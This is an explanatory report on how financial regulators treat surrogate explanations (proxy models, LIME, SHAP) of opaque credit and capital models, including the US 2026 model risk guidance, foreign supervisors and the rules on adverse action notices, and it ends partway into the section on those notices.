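# Surrogate explanations of opaque models: what financial regulators have accepted, and what AI auditors can learn

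## What surrogate explanations are and who asks for them

A surrogate explanation is a simple stand-in for a predictive model that is too complicated to read. People use it to explain how the model behaves in general or why it produced a particular result. Banks rely on surrogate explanations because they must account to supervisors and customers for the models that help them decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against it. Researchers who study large language models now build related stand-ins, so banks' experience has become relevant to AI auditors.

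Suppose a lender has always scored applicants with a scorecard, which sorts each characteristic of a credit record into bands and gives every band a fixed number of points. The characteristics might include utilization (the share of available credit in use), late payments and the age of the file. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, explain that each band's value reflects how common the band is among past borrowers who defaulted, relative to those who repaid, and that a logistic regression then sets how heavily each characteristic counts. The score is the sum of the points. A clerk can find out why an applicant scored badly by looking for the rows where the applicant lost points. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

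One drawback of this simplicity is that a band has the same value in every file. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, utilization of 85 percent gets the same value in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments and in a two-year file with recent arrears.

Now the lender switches to gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Boosting software builds one tree, measures its errors, builds another to correct them, and repeats the process. The final score is the sum of all the trees' predictions. A model built with XGBoost, a popular program of this type, can contain thousands of trees, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that the nonprofit research center FinRegLab based on discussions with banks including Citibank and JPMorgan Chase. The lender gains a model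 that is more sensitive to context. A missed payment on a card that the borrower hardly uses may signal much less risk than one on a card in constant use, and the trees can pick up the difference without a developer specifying it. They can also treat very low and very high utilization as riskier than moderate utilization.

That same sensitivity rules out a points table. An 85 percent utilization rate no longer earns a fixed number of points, because its effect depends on everything else in the file. The lender owns the trees and could print every question in them, but nobody could tell from the printout what utilization did to one applicant's score. XGBoost provides its own rankings of feature importance, but *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) points out that none of them shows how a feature influences the prediction.

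The old scorecard's arithmetic is open, but the choices behind it often are not. FinRegLab imagines developers who have four nearly identical measures of an applicant's highest credit limit and keep two without really understanding what risk those two capture. When inputs rise and fall together, as they usually do in credit data, the regression weights are also uncertain. The trees are not guaranteed to be more accurate, either. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) reports a comparison on public credit bureau data in which a basic scorecard did surprisingly well against boosting, apparently because the data were simple and carefully prepared by hand.

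### The basic terms

The lender's trees are an opaque model, meaning that the path from inputs to output is too complex for a person to follow directly. Developers build an inherently interpretable model under constraints so that people can read its workings. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, gives two examples: single decision trees and generalized additive models, which work out a separate effect for each input and add the effects up. Interpretability is a matter of degree, since a person can read a tree with four levels but not one with forty. FinRegLab cautions that models labeled "inherently interpretable" can still involve complex mathematics.

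A post-hoc explanation is one made after the model exists, without changing the model. Surrogates are post-hoc explanations, and there are two kinds, which differ in how much of the model's behavior they cover.

A global surrogate, or proxy model, covers the whole population. The lender could train one small decision tree to reproduce the scores that the boosted trees gave all of last year's applicants. If the lender instead trained the small tree on whether borrowers repaid, it would be a benchmark model, which makes its own predictions of repayment. A benchmark model is useful for comparison, but it explains nothing about the boosted trees, even where the two agree.

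A local surrogate covers one case and its near neighbors. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The analyst generates artificial applicants who differ somewhat from the real one, runs each through the opaque model, and gives the closest ones the most weight. The analyst then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted points. Its coefficients suggest how small changes to this applicant's file would move the score. They apply only to this applicant, and they depend on how the analyst decides which artificial applicants count as close.

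Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. Accuracy is how well the model predicts defaults, so an explanation can be faithful to an inaccurate model. LIME includes a fidelity measure of how well the small model tracks the large one. But a surrogate can match the outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. With FinRegLab's overlapping credit-limit measures, for example, the boosted trees might use one measure and the proxy another. Because the two measures move together, the proxy would reproduce the scores very well, but its explanation would cite an input that the trees barely use.

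Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research on cognitive load which suggests that people can keep track of only about seven rules. A surrogate small enough to follow will therefore lose some fidelity, because it leaves out much of what a model with several thousand trees does.

"Explainability" and "interpretability" have no settled meanings in official documents. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use explainability for why a model gave an output, and interpretability for how its inner workings produced it. They note that the US standards agency NIST uses the two terms the other way round.

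### Two senses of "surrogate"

In the strict sense, a surrogate is a model fitted to the predictions of another model. FinRegLab uses the word this way. Its appendix puts small decision trees, rule sets, regressions and LIME under "surrogate models" and lists SHAP separately as a measure of feature importance.

SHAP is software for estimating Shapley values, an idea from game theory about how to divide a joint result fairly among the players. To explain a credit score, the method starts with the average score, reveals the applicant's characteristics one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected score. These changes depend on the order of the characteristics, so the method averages them over all possible orders. The result is one number per characteristic, and the numbers add up to the difference between the average score and the applicant's.

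Whether such a list counts as a surrogate depends on the definition. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, proposed treating every explanation of a prediction as a model, and defined an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". SHAP and LIME both fit that broad definition, because each replaces the opaque model, for one case, with a short sum of contributions. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with a particular choice of weights, and one version of SHAP works by fitting that regression. *midr* (2025), which presents a software package for decomposing opaque models, describes LIME as a local surrogate and notes that LIME's linear form fits the definition of an additive attribution method.

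The argument for keeping the senses apart is that most attributions are computed by querying the opaque model directly. A proxy can give an applicant a different score than the lender's model did, whereas Shapley values, if calculated exactly, always add up to the real score.

Contributions can add up to the correct total and still be divided incorrectly. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a declined applicant with a recent serious delinquency and utilization of 53 percent. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, delinquency contributed most to the shortfall. When they used passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar and whose average utilization was 27 percent, revolving credit contributed most. Only the reference group, the set of people against whom the method measures the applicant, had changed. Different attribution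 methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

The wide sense is therefore better for deciding what needs checking. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the same view in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), which describes post-hoc explanations in general as approximations whose accuracy the lender must be able to validate. From here on, "surrogate explanation" has the wide sense, while "surrogate model" and "proxy model" have the strict one.

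FinRegLab reports that some lenders once used linear proxies to explain their machine learning models, that practitioners now widely consider those explanations too inaccurate for notices to refused applicants, and that lenders increasingly use Shapley values instead. This is a move away from surrogates in the strict sense, but in the wide sense lenders replaced one kind of surrogate with another that they had better grounds to trust.

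### Three audiences

An explanation can be good enough for one reader and useless to another. FinRegLab says no single definition or metric of transparency suits every circumstance, because bank staff, regulators and borrowers need different information at different times. In lending, three audiences matter most.

The supervisor wants to know whether the model as a whole is sound: whether the relationships it has learned make sense, whether they will hold up when conditions change, and whether people at the bank other than its developers have tested it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other federal banking agencies in April 2026, includes comparison with other models and "interpretability measures" among the ways a bank can assess a model's design. The agencies do not name an interpretability method. For the lender with the boosted trees,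 suitable evidence might be a chart showing that predicted risk rises with missed payments across the whole range of applicants, since a supervisor could learn very little about the model from the reasons for one refusal.

Refused applicants want to know why they were refused, and US law entitles them to the principal reasons. An applicant who reads about a default on a student loan that never existed can dispute the record. One whose record is correct may learn what to change, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a layperson may be better served by a statement such as that the mortgage would have been approved if the average debt had been 15 percent lower. Applicants need a local explanation, one that is accurate for their own case, so high average fidelity is not enough. A proxy that agreed with the boosted trees on 95 of every 100 decisions would still contradict them on 5,000 applications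 out of 100,000, and each of those applicants could get reasons that describe the proxy rather than the model that decided their case.

The remaining audience is the authority that decides whether a bank may use a model to calculate its capital. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is money that can absorb losses, and international rules allow some of them to calculate the amount with their own estimates of default. A model that understates risk leaves the bank with too little capital, so the authority asks whether the bank can rely on it. In 2001, when the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, was preparing to allow such models, it objected to any "black box" that the bank's own personnel did not understand well. In the European Union, a bank needs explicit permission from its supervisor, which for the largest euro-area banks is the European Central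 Bank. The ECB's guide to internal models (2025) explains how it decides and includes a new section on machine learning. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), summarizes the section's aim as ensuring that such models are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has already used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

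One institution can fill more than one of these audience roles. The ECB, for example, both supervises banks and approves their capital models. A lender may also have to explain a single model to all three audiences, and will probably need a different explanation for each.

### Five degrees of acceptance

Claims that regulators "accept" a method such as SHAP can mean very different things. Five descriptions cover most of the ground.

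| Degree | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Named in an official text | A supervisor or standard-setter mentions the method as one that firms can use |
| Allowed if validated | An authority lets firms rely on the method, or on its whole class, provided they can show that the results are accurate |
| Examined without public objection | A supervisor has reviewed a firm's use of the method and has published no criticism |
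| In industry use without any ruling | Firms use the method and no authority has pronounced on it |
| Rejected | An authority, or settled professional opinion, rules the method out for a stated purpose |

The order only roughly reflects strength, because naming a method can be a weaker endorsement than it seems. In a 2025 paper summarized by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors names Shapley values and LIME as tools that could accompany a complex AI system. But it also asks insurers to recognize the tools' limits, and to consider a simpler model where the limits or the risks are serious.

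*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) is the clearest case of "allowed if validated", though the CFPB wrote in it that validation might not be possible with less interpretable models. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the statutory duty to give reasons remains.

Examination without objection is the hardest degree to document, because supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that the Swiss supervisor FINMA looked more closely at explainability where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors. This implies that such reviews take place, but not that any particular method has passed one.

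Industry use is much easier to establish. FinRegLab describes lenders applying a version of SHAP to boosted trees, and a related method, integrated gradients, to neural networks, to produce the reasons they give refused applicants. The two US statutes that govern those reasons prescribe no method. Shapley values can therefore count as "named in an official text" for insurers and as "in industry use without any ruling" for American lenders. A claim that a method is accepted means little unless it specifies the purpose and the authority.

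A rejection of surrogates needs the same careful reading. The verdict against using proxy models for notices to refused applicants comes from FinRegLab and reflects practitioners' experience. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, convened the working group behind the guide, but the guide carries a notice that the federal government does not endorse it. The verdict covers only these notices, so it does not stop a developer from using a proxy to get a rough picture of a new model.

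An examiner who looks at a bank's explanations and raises no complaint has not necessarily approved them. The examiner may not have tested the method, or may have had no standard to test it against. Silence has become even weaker evidence of approval in the United States, where the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies state in their 2026 guidance that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. An American bank could therefore depart from the guidance altogether and hear nothing about it. Explicit permission of the kind the ECB grants is much better evidence, but it is permission to use a model to calculate capital. A bank that wanted to reuse the same explanation method for refused applicants would have to justify it separately.

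## What bank supervisors ask of an opaque model

Bank supervisors treat an explanation of a model as one piece of evidence about the bank's model risk management, the system by which the bank builds, checks, approves and monitors its models. In the United States, federal agencies described what that system should look like in guidance issued in 2011, and the OCC did so in a 2021 handbook for its examiners. New guidance replaced both in April 2026.

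### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued model risk guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The agencies defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. That definition covers both a lender's old scorecard and the boosted trees that replace it.

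The agencies thought a model could do harm either because it contained errors or because people used a sound model for a purpose its developers never intended. An explanation offers little protection against such misuse. If a lender applies decision trees trained on credit card customers to small businesses, even an accurate explanation will give reasons that make sense only for credit cards.

Supervisors expected developers to document a model's design, theory and logic, and generally to support them with published research and sound industry practice. For a scorecard, an analyst can explain in a sentence why each characteristic should predict default. For boosted trees, published research supports the algorithm, but nobody has a theory for each of the thousands of splits it selects.

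Validators check the developers' work to find out whether the model performs as intended and where it becomes unreliable. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the 2011 and 2026 texts both divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To judge whether a model's design is conceptually sound, a validator asks whether the data represent the people who will apply, whether the assumptions hold, and whether the inputs are sensibly related to repayment. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If the trees gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3 percent chance of default, about 300 of them should have defaulted, and 500 defaults would be a reason to recalibrate or rebuild the model. Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks as customers, products and markets change.

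Opacity hinders outcomes analysis little, since a validator can count defaults without understanding the model's trees. It makes conceptual soundness much harder to assess, and counting defaults more carefully cannot fully make up for that. The agencies wanted banks to test their models on extreme inputs and in scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations". A lender that trained its model on data from a long expansion has no recession defaults to count, so to judge how the model would perform in a recession, it has to know which relationships the model relies on and whether they would hold if unemployment rose.

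The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was effective challenge, which the agencies defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. They thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a chart of the trees' predictions shows risk falling slightly between an applicant's fifth missed payment and the sixth, perhaps because the few people in the data with six missed payments happened to repay. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to overlook the problem, one who can't read the chart will miss it, and one without influence can report it but can't stop the launch.

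The agencies doubted that the people who use a model would scrutinize it. Users are less likely to question a result that favors them, and they may believe that a model carries little risk because its decisions have turned out well for the bank. For instance, a sales team paid by loan volume may question a surprising decision only when it is a refusal.

### The OCC's handbook

The OCC addressed AI by name in *Model Risk Management* (August 2021), a booklet in its examiners' handbook. It observed that some AI meets the definition of a model and some may not. Either way, it wanted a bank's controls to match the risk of the function the AI supports. An underwriting system would therefore need tighter controls than a marketing tool, whether or not the bank called them models.

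Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the OCC defined explainability in the booklet as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand an AI system's processes and outcomes. When a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the OCC called for determining whether the level of explainability suited the model's particular use. It also told examiners to check whether a bank considered explainability when rating a model's risk.

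The OCC withdrew the booklet on April 17, 2026, in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Of the three American documents, the booklet dealt most directly with explainability, and its main idea is still sensible for a bank to adopt. For each model that is hard to check on theoretical grounds, someone should decide in writing how much explanation the intended use requires before anyone produces the explanation.

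### One sentence on interpretability

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It is much more concise than SR 11-7. The agencies kept validation and effective challenge but, as Orrick notes, dropped the detailed treatment of topics such as checking computer code, reviewing staff overrides of a model, and specific benchmarking procedures.

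The agencies mention interpretability only in the passage on conceptual soundness. They accept that reviewing the underlying theory can matter for some models, but suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" could be more practical for the rest.

This is a concession to lenders that use boosted trees. They can show what the model learned and let reviewers judge whether it makes economic sense, rather than invent a theory for relationships that an algorithm found. Under the sentence, interpretability evidence can also substitute for theory when reviewers judge a model's design. The agencies do not address whether the same evidence would be enough for a refused applicant.

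The wording is loose, however. "May be more practical" is a claim about convenience, and the agencies do not suggest that an interpretability measure is as good as a sound theory. They also do not define "interpretability measure", which could cover SHAP values averaged over a portfolio, a small proxy tree, or a chart of how predicted risk changes with one input. The "or" lets a bank choose benchmarking and skip interpretability, even though a benchmark model cannot explain the trees.

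The agencies also set no standard of accuracy for an interpretability measure. Their next sentence comes closest, describing sound practice as critical analysis of "both the quality and extent of developmental evidence". A chart that a bank offers in place of a theory is surely part of that evidence, so a reviewer can reasonably ask how the developers computed it, which reference group they used, and whether a different choice would have changed the chart. This is an inference from the text that a bank could dispute.

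The 2011 definition of a model was wide enough to include a proxy model, which uses statistical techniques to turn applicants' data into scores. A bank would have had to validate the proxy as well as the model it explained. The 2026 definition covers only "complex" quantitative methods, so it might exclude a proxy tree with four levels because its developers kept it small enough to read. It would still be prudent to validate the proxy, since a reviewer who uses it relies on its estimates.

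Effective challenge now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The agencies say the quality of validation depends more on the rigor of the review than on where the reviewers sit in the organization. Orrick calls this a notable shift from 2011, when the agencies discussed reporting lines and pay in detail. The shift could weaken the checks on explanations in particular. Developers usually choose the method, the reference group and the charts that go into the file, so a validator who only reads the file sees the model as its developers wished to present it. Validators anywhere in the organization can address this simply by recomputing a sample of the explanations with different settings.

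### How far the 2026 guidance reaches

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticize a bank for non-compliance. *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC's notice to the banks it supervises, words the promise slightly differently, saying that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism. This suggests that a departure from the guidance could still count against a bank as part of a wider finding, such as one of unsafe practice.

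The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The old threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are numerous or complex enough to expose it to significant risk, which could well be true of a small lender that approves most of its loans with boosted trees.

Smaller banks may face questions about AI even if they have no federal standard to meet. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, which Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

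### Generative and agentic models

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to use their own risk management and governance to decide on controls. A commentary in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the hardest concerns themselves. The exclusion also limits how much of the American guidance an auditor of frontier models can borrow directly.

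The OCC listed "lack of explainability" among the governance challenges of more advanced AI in a risk report, which the law firm Goodwin summarizes in *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). It also listed validation, where industry approaches were still evolving. In April, the three agencies also announced that they would ask the public for information about model risk and banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

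On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin announcing a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) explains that SR 26-2 still governs models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic models. It covers ordinary uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and the OCC intends to update it regularly.

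The framework ties a bank's controls to the consequences of failure. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant less autonomy for the system, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

Explainability has a modest role in this scheme. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it is one of several factors a bank could weigh when classifying a use, along with the reversibility of the decision, the sensitivity of the data and the system's autonomy. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks for systems that change often or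 give different answers to the same question. The OCC also notes that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, and that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain.

Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. In practice, it probably affects what examiners and banks discuss. A lender that used a language model to read applicants' bank statements might have to discuss what happens when the model misreads one, who would notice, and how quickly staff could switch the model off. The lender could answer all these questions without explaining how the model reads a statement.

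### Models that a bank buys

Many banks use models they did not build. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

Under SR 26-2, the principles of model risk management apply to a purchased model even if the vendor withholds the code, data or methodology. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe sound practice as understanding the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, then monitoring whether it stays accurate and fit for its purpose. A bank that has the vendor customize a model should document and justify the adjustments.

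Supervisors differ on how to treat a model when its vendor discloses too little about it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the American agencies accepted in 2011 that a bank might have to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs and observing the output. Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that validation may have to rely on the best available information. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, treats a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it.

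A bank has fewer explanation methods to choose from when it buys a model. It can fit a proxy model or run LIME without seeing any code, because both need only inputs and outputs, but the vendor must be willing to score the artificial applicants that LIME generates. Integrated gradients, which some lenders use on neural networks, require access to the network itself. A bank would do well to settle these points before it signs the contract. The rules on such contracts may change. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) opened a consultation in September, and its *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) extended the deadline in November.

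### Britain, Canada and the insurance supervisors

Few countries have written guidance on model risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that only a couple explicitly mentioned explainability. They thought the others implied it, because a board cannot challenge a model and a developer cannot document its logic if nobody can explain how it works.

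Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) explicitly addresses explainability in its supervisory statement SS1/23 of May 2023, describing it as how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The PRA treats a lack of explainability as one of the things that make a model complex. Complexity helps determine how risky a model is, and riskier models get more frequent and intensive checks. A British bank may therefore use an opaque model but should expect to do more work to justify it.

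Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that such rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it. The rules are still easy to defend, because mistakes are more likely to survive in a model that reviewers cannot read. But extra checks may not provide the missing explanation, since a validator can examine an opaque model four times a year instead of once and still be unable to say why it reached a result.

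The 2024 British survey found that firms used feature importance and SHAP more than any other explanation methods, but the PRA does not appear to have ruled on any particular method.

In the November 2023 draft of its guideline E-23, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) expected validators to make sure that a model was understandable to the relevant stakeholders. Validators would then have to test whether those stakeholders understood the explanation, as well as testing the model on its data. A SHAP chart that satisfied the modeling team could fail if the lending managers who had to act on it drew the wrong conclusion. The final guideline may differ from the draft, so a Canadian bank should work from the final version. In separate work with the Global Risk Institute, OSFI listed four things that determine how much explanation is enough: what needs explaining,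 to whom, how much depends on the decision, and how complex the model is.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) goes further than any of these bank supervisors in naming methods. Its July 2025 paper sets out a range of options for complex AI. An insurer could deploy only simple, explainable systems. It could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune the traditional models that make the decisions. Or supervisors could let insurers deploy a complex system only if they use tools such as Shapley values or LIME.

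The IAIS cautions that explanation tools have limits, and it suggests documented safeguards, such as human oversight and tighter data management, when a system is too complex to explain to the desired level. If a system cannot be relied on in unfamiliar conditions, the IAIS wants it to fail safely or pass the case to a person.

One of the IAIS's examples shows how an insurer could meet a requirement to use Shapley values and still mislead a customer. In it, an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40 percent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 percent and location 20 percent. Shapley values divide up the gap between this customer's premium and an average one, so the percentages are shares of that gap, which the customer never sees. A driver might easily conclude that a clean record would cut the premium by 40 percent, which does not follow.

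### Models that set capital

Supervisors have stricter powers over the models that set a bank's capital. For credit risk, banks that use their own default estimates follow the Basel Committee's internal ratings-based approach. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain that, under the international standards, the board and senior management are responsible for understanding the consequences and limits of the results. The method must be conceptually sound, fit for its purpose and good at predicting.

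One requirement of this approach is that the results be "plausible and intuitive". The Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets authority warned in 2024 that AI might not meet this requirement, because it sometimes produces unintuitive results that turn out to estimate credit exposure better than traditional models do.

How serious the conflict is depends on what "intuitive" means. Many useful discoveries would fail if an expert had to have predicted the pattern. A more lenient reading requires only that an expert find the pattern reasonable once it is pointed out. For example, boosted trees might treat borrowers who use almost none of their available credit as riskier than moderate users. That pattern could pass the lenient test, because people who barely use credit leave little evidence of how they repay. But the expert judges the pattern as the explanation presents it, so an unfaithful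 explanation could make a bad model look plausible. A bank that relies on the lenient reading first needs good evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for banks in the European Union, consulted on machine learning in capital models and published a follow-up report in 2023. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the report acknowledged that more complex models may perform better but are harder to understand, and it asked banks to balance the two by avoiding unnecessary complexity. The banks it surveyed reported several ways of explaining such models, including counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change that would have altered a result. The EBA recorded these methods without recommending them.

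The European Central Bank's 2025 guide also requires that a model's performance justify its complexity. In practice, a bank needs to build a simpler model for comparison, because it cannot make that case without one. If a tree-based model identifies defaulters only slightly better than a logistic regression, the gain may not be worth the loss of readability.

Intesa Sanpaolo's use of machine learning for capital is evidence that a bank can overcome these obstacles and satisfy a European authority with such a model. It is much weaker evidence about SHAP or any other explanation method, because Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't describe how the bank explained the model.

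### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

Some researchers think the requirements for explanation are too strict. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, December 2024) suggested that authorities spell out what they expect of explanations, and say which qualities matter when a firm chooses a technique and judges how well it works. The paper came from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, as did a bolder proposal by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues in September 2025. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues were giving their own views, not those of the Basel Committee.

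They begin with the fairly conventional rule that, for critical activities, a firm would use either an inherently explainable model or an opaque one with sufficiently informative explanation techniques. The opaque model would probably need several techniques at once, because different readers need different explanations. Developers would have to justify a complex model by showing how much it improved on simpler ones under various conditions.

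They then propose a waiver. A supervisor could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. In return, the bank would test often whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, sometimes with outside testers, and monitor its outputs continuously. It would also use automatic circuit breakers to halt the model in extreme situations. Where a failure could seriously hurt the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

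When banks use opaque models to calculate capital requirements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest confining the models to certain risks and exposures, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below the result of the regulator's standard method. This lets a supervisor limit the damage from a faulty model without understanding the fault. If the standard method gives $100 million for a portfolio, the opaque model gives $60 million, and the floor is 70 percent, the bank must hold $70 million. With a floor of 85 percent, it must hold $85 million.

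Their main argument against a ban is that if banks may not use their best models for regulatory purposes, they have less reason to develop them for managing risk, and both banks and customers lose the benefits. This argument has some force, because a readable model that misses half of the bad loans is not safe, and a supervisor who insisted on it would be putting readability ahead of the bank's safety.

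But the waiver depends on knowing that the opaque model is better. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute have pointed out that complex models do not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. Even when a complex model has a clear advantage, that advantage has only been shown on past data. Banks hold capital for severe downturns, which are rare, so a bank may have plenty of evidence about ordinary years and almost none about the downturns that matter most. The American agencies' 2011 warning also applies here, since good results so far can persuade people that a model carries little risk.

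A floor corrects the total amount of capital but leaves the model's errors in place. If the bank also uses the model to set interest rates, it will charge too little to the borrowers whose risk the model underestimates, and will attract more of them. The IAIS has the same worry about insurers, whose underpriced risks could go undetected in an unexplained model and eventually reach the balance sheet. A stricter floor also weakens the incentive to build a better model, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want to preserve. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC accepted conservative adjustments to a model's output as a useful tool, "though not an excuse to avoid improving models."

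Refusing the waiver does not guarantee a good explanation either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy and instability among the known faults of explanation techniques, and warn that supervisors' staff need more training to assess what firms submit. A bank that must explain its model may submit a poor explanation whose flaws nobody at the authority can identify. Admitting that the model is only partly explainable, and tightly limiting its use, could be safer.

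The waiver therefore makes most sense where results arrive quickly and in large numbers, and where a bank can switch the model off without much disruption. Fraud detection often meets these conditions, but long-term lending is a poor fit because the bank has already made the loans by the time defaults reveal a mistake. For capital models, the case for a waiver is weak unless the bank has also tested how the model behaves under conditions much worse than those in its data.

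### What each text accepts

The insurance supervisors come closest to endorsing particular methods. Most of the other texts concern a property of the model or a broad class of evidence and leave the bank to choose and defend a method.

| Text | Method or evidence named | Condition | Degree of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | Comparison with alternative theories and approaches | Effective challenge by people able to bring about changes | None now; withdrawn in April 2026 |
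| OCC handbook (US, 2021) | Explainability in general | A level that suits the model's use | None now; withdrawn in April 2026 |
| SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | "Interpretability measures" | No enforceable condition; generative and agentic AI excluded | Named in an official text, but only as a class |
| OCC examiner framework (US, November 2026) | Explainability as one factor in classifying risk | Controls that match the consequences of failure | No ruling on any method |
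| PRA SS1/23 (UK, 2023) | Explainability as one factor in a model's complexity | Closer checks on riskier models | SHAP is in industry use without any ruling |
| OSFI draft E-23 (Canada, 2023) | A model that stakeholders can understand | Confirmation by validators | No ruling on any method |
| IAIS paper (insurance, 2025) | Shapley values and LIME | Recognition of their limits; a simpler model considered where risks are high | Named in an official text |
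| EBA follow-up report (EU, 2023) | Counterfactuals, among the methods banks reported | No unnecessary complexity | In industry use without any ruling |
| Permission for capital models (euro area) | An adequately explainable model | "Plausible and intuitive" results; performance that justifies the complexity | Permission applies to the model and does not approve an explanation method for other uses |

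## What a refused applicant must be told in the United States

A bank has some freedom to decide how much explanation of a model its supervisor needs, but much less in deciding what to tell an applicant it refuses credit. Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a refusal is based on a credit report. The most detailed instructions date from the era of scorecards, so a lender that uses boosted trees has to work out how to apply them to a model with no points table.

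### When reasons are due and what they must contain

Lenders must give an adverse action notice when they refuse an application, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit. Once an application is complete, they have 30 days to notify the applicant. They can send the reasons with the notice or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty can arise as early as prequalification. The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, treats a lender as having denied an application if it tells someone at that stage that it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy.

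In 1983, a federal appeals court said the notice was meant to protect and educate consumers. The CFPB explains that lenders who know they must give reasons are less likely to discriminate.

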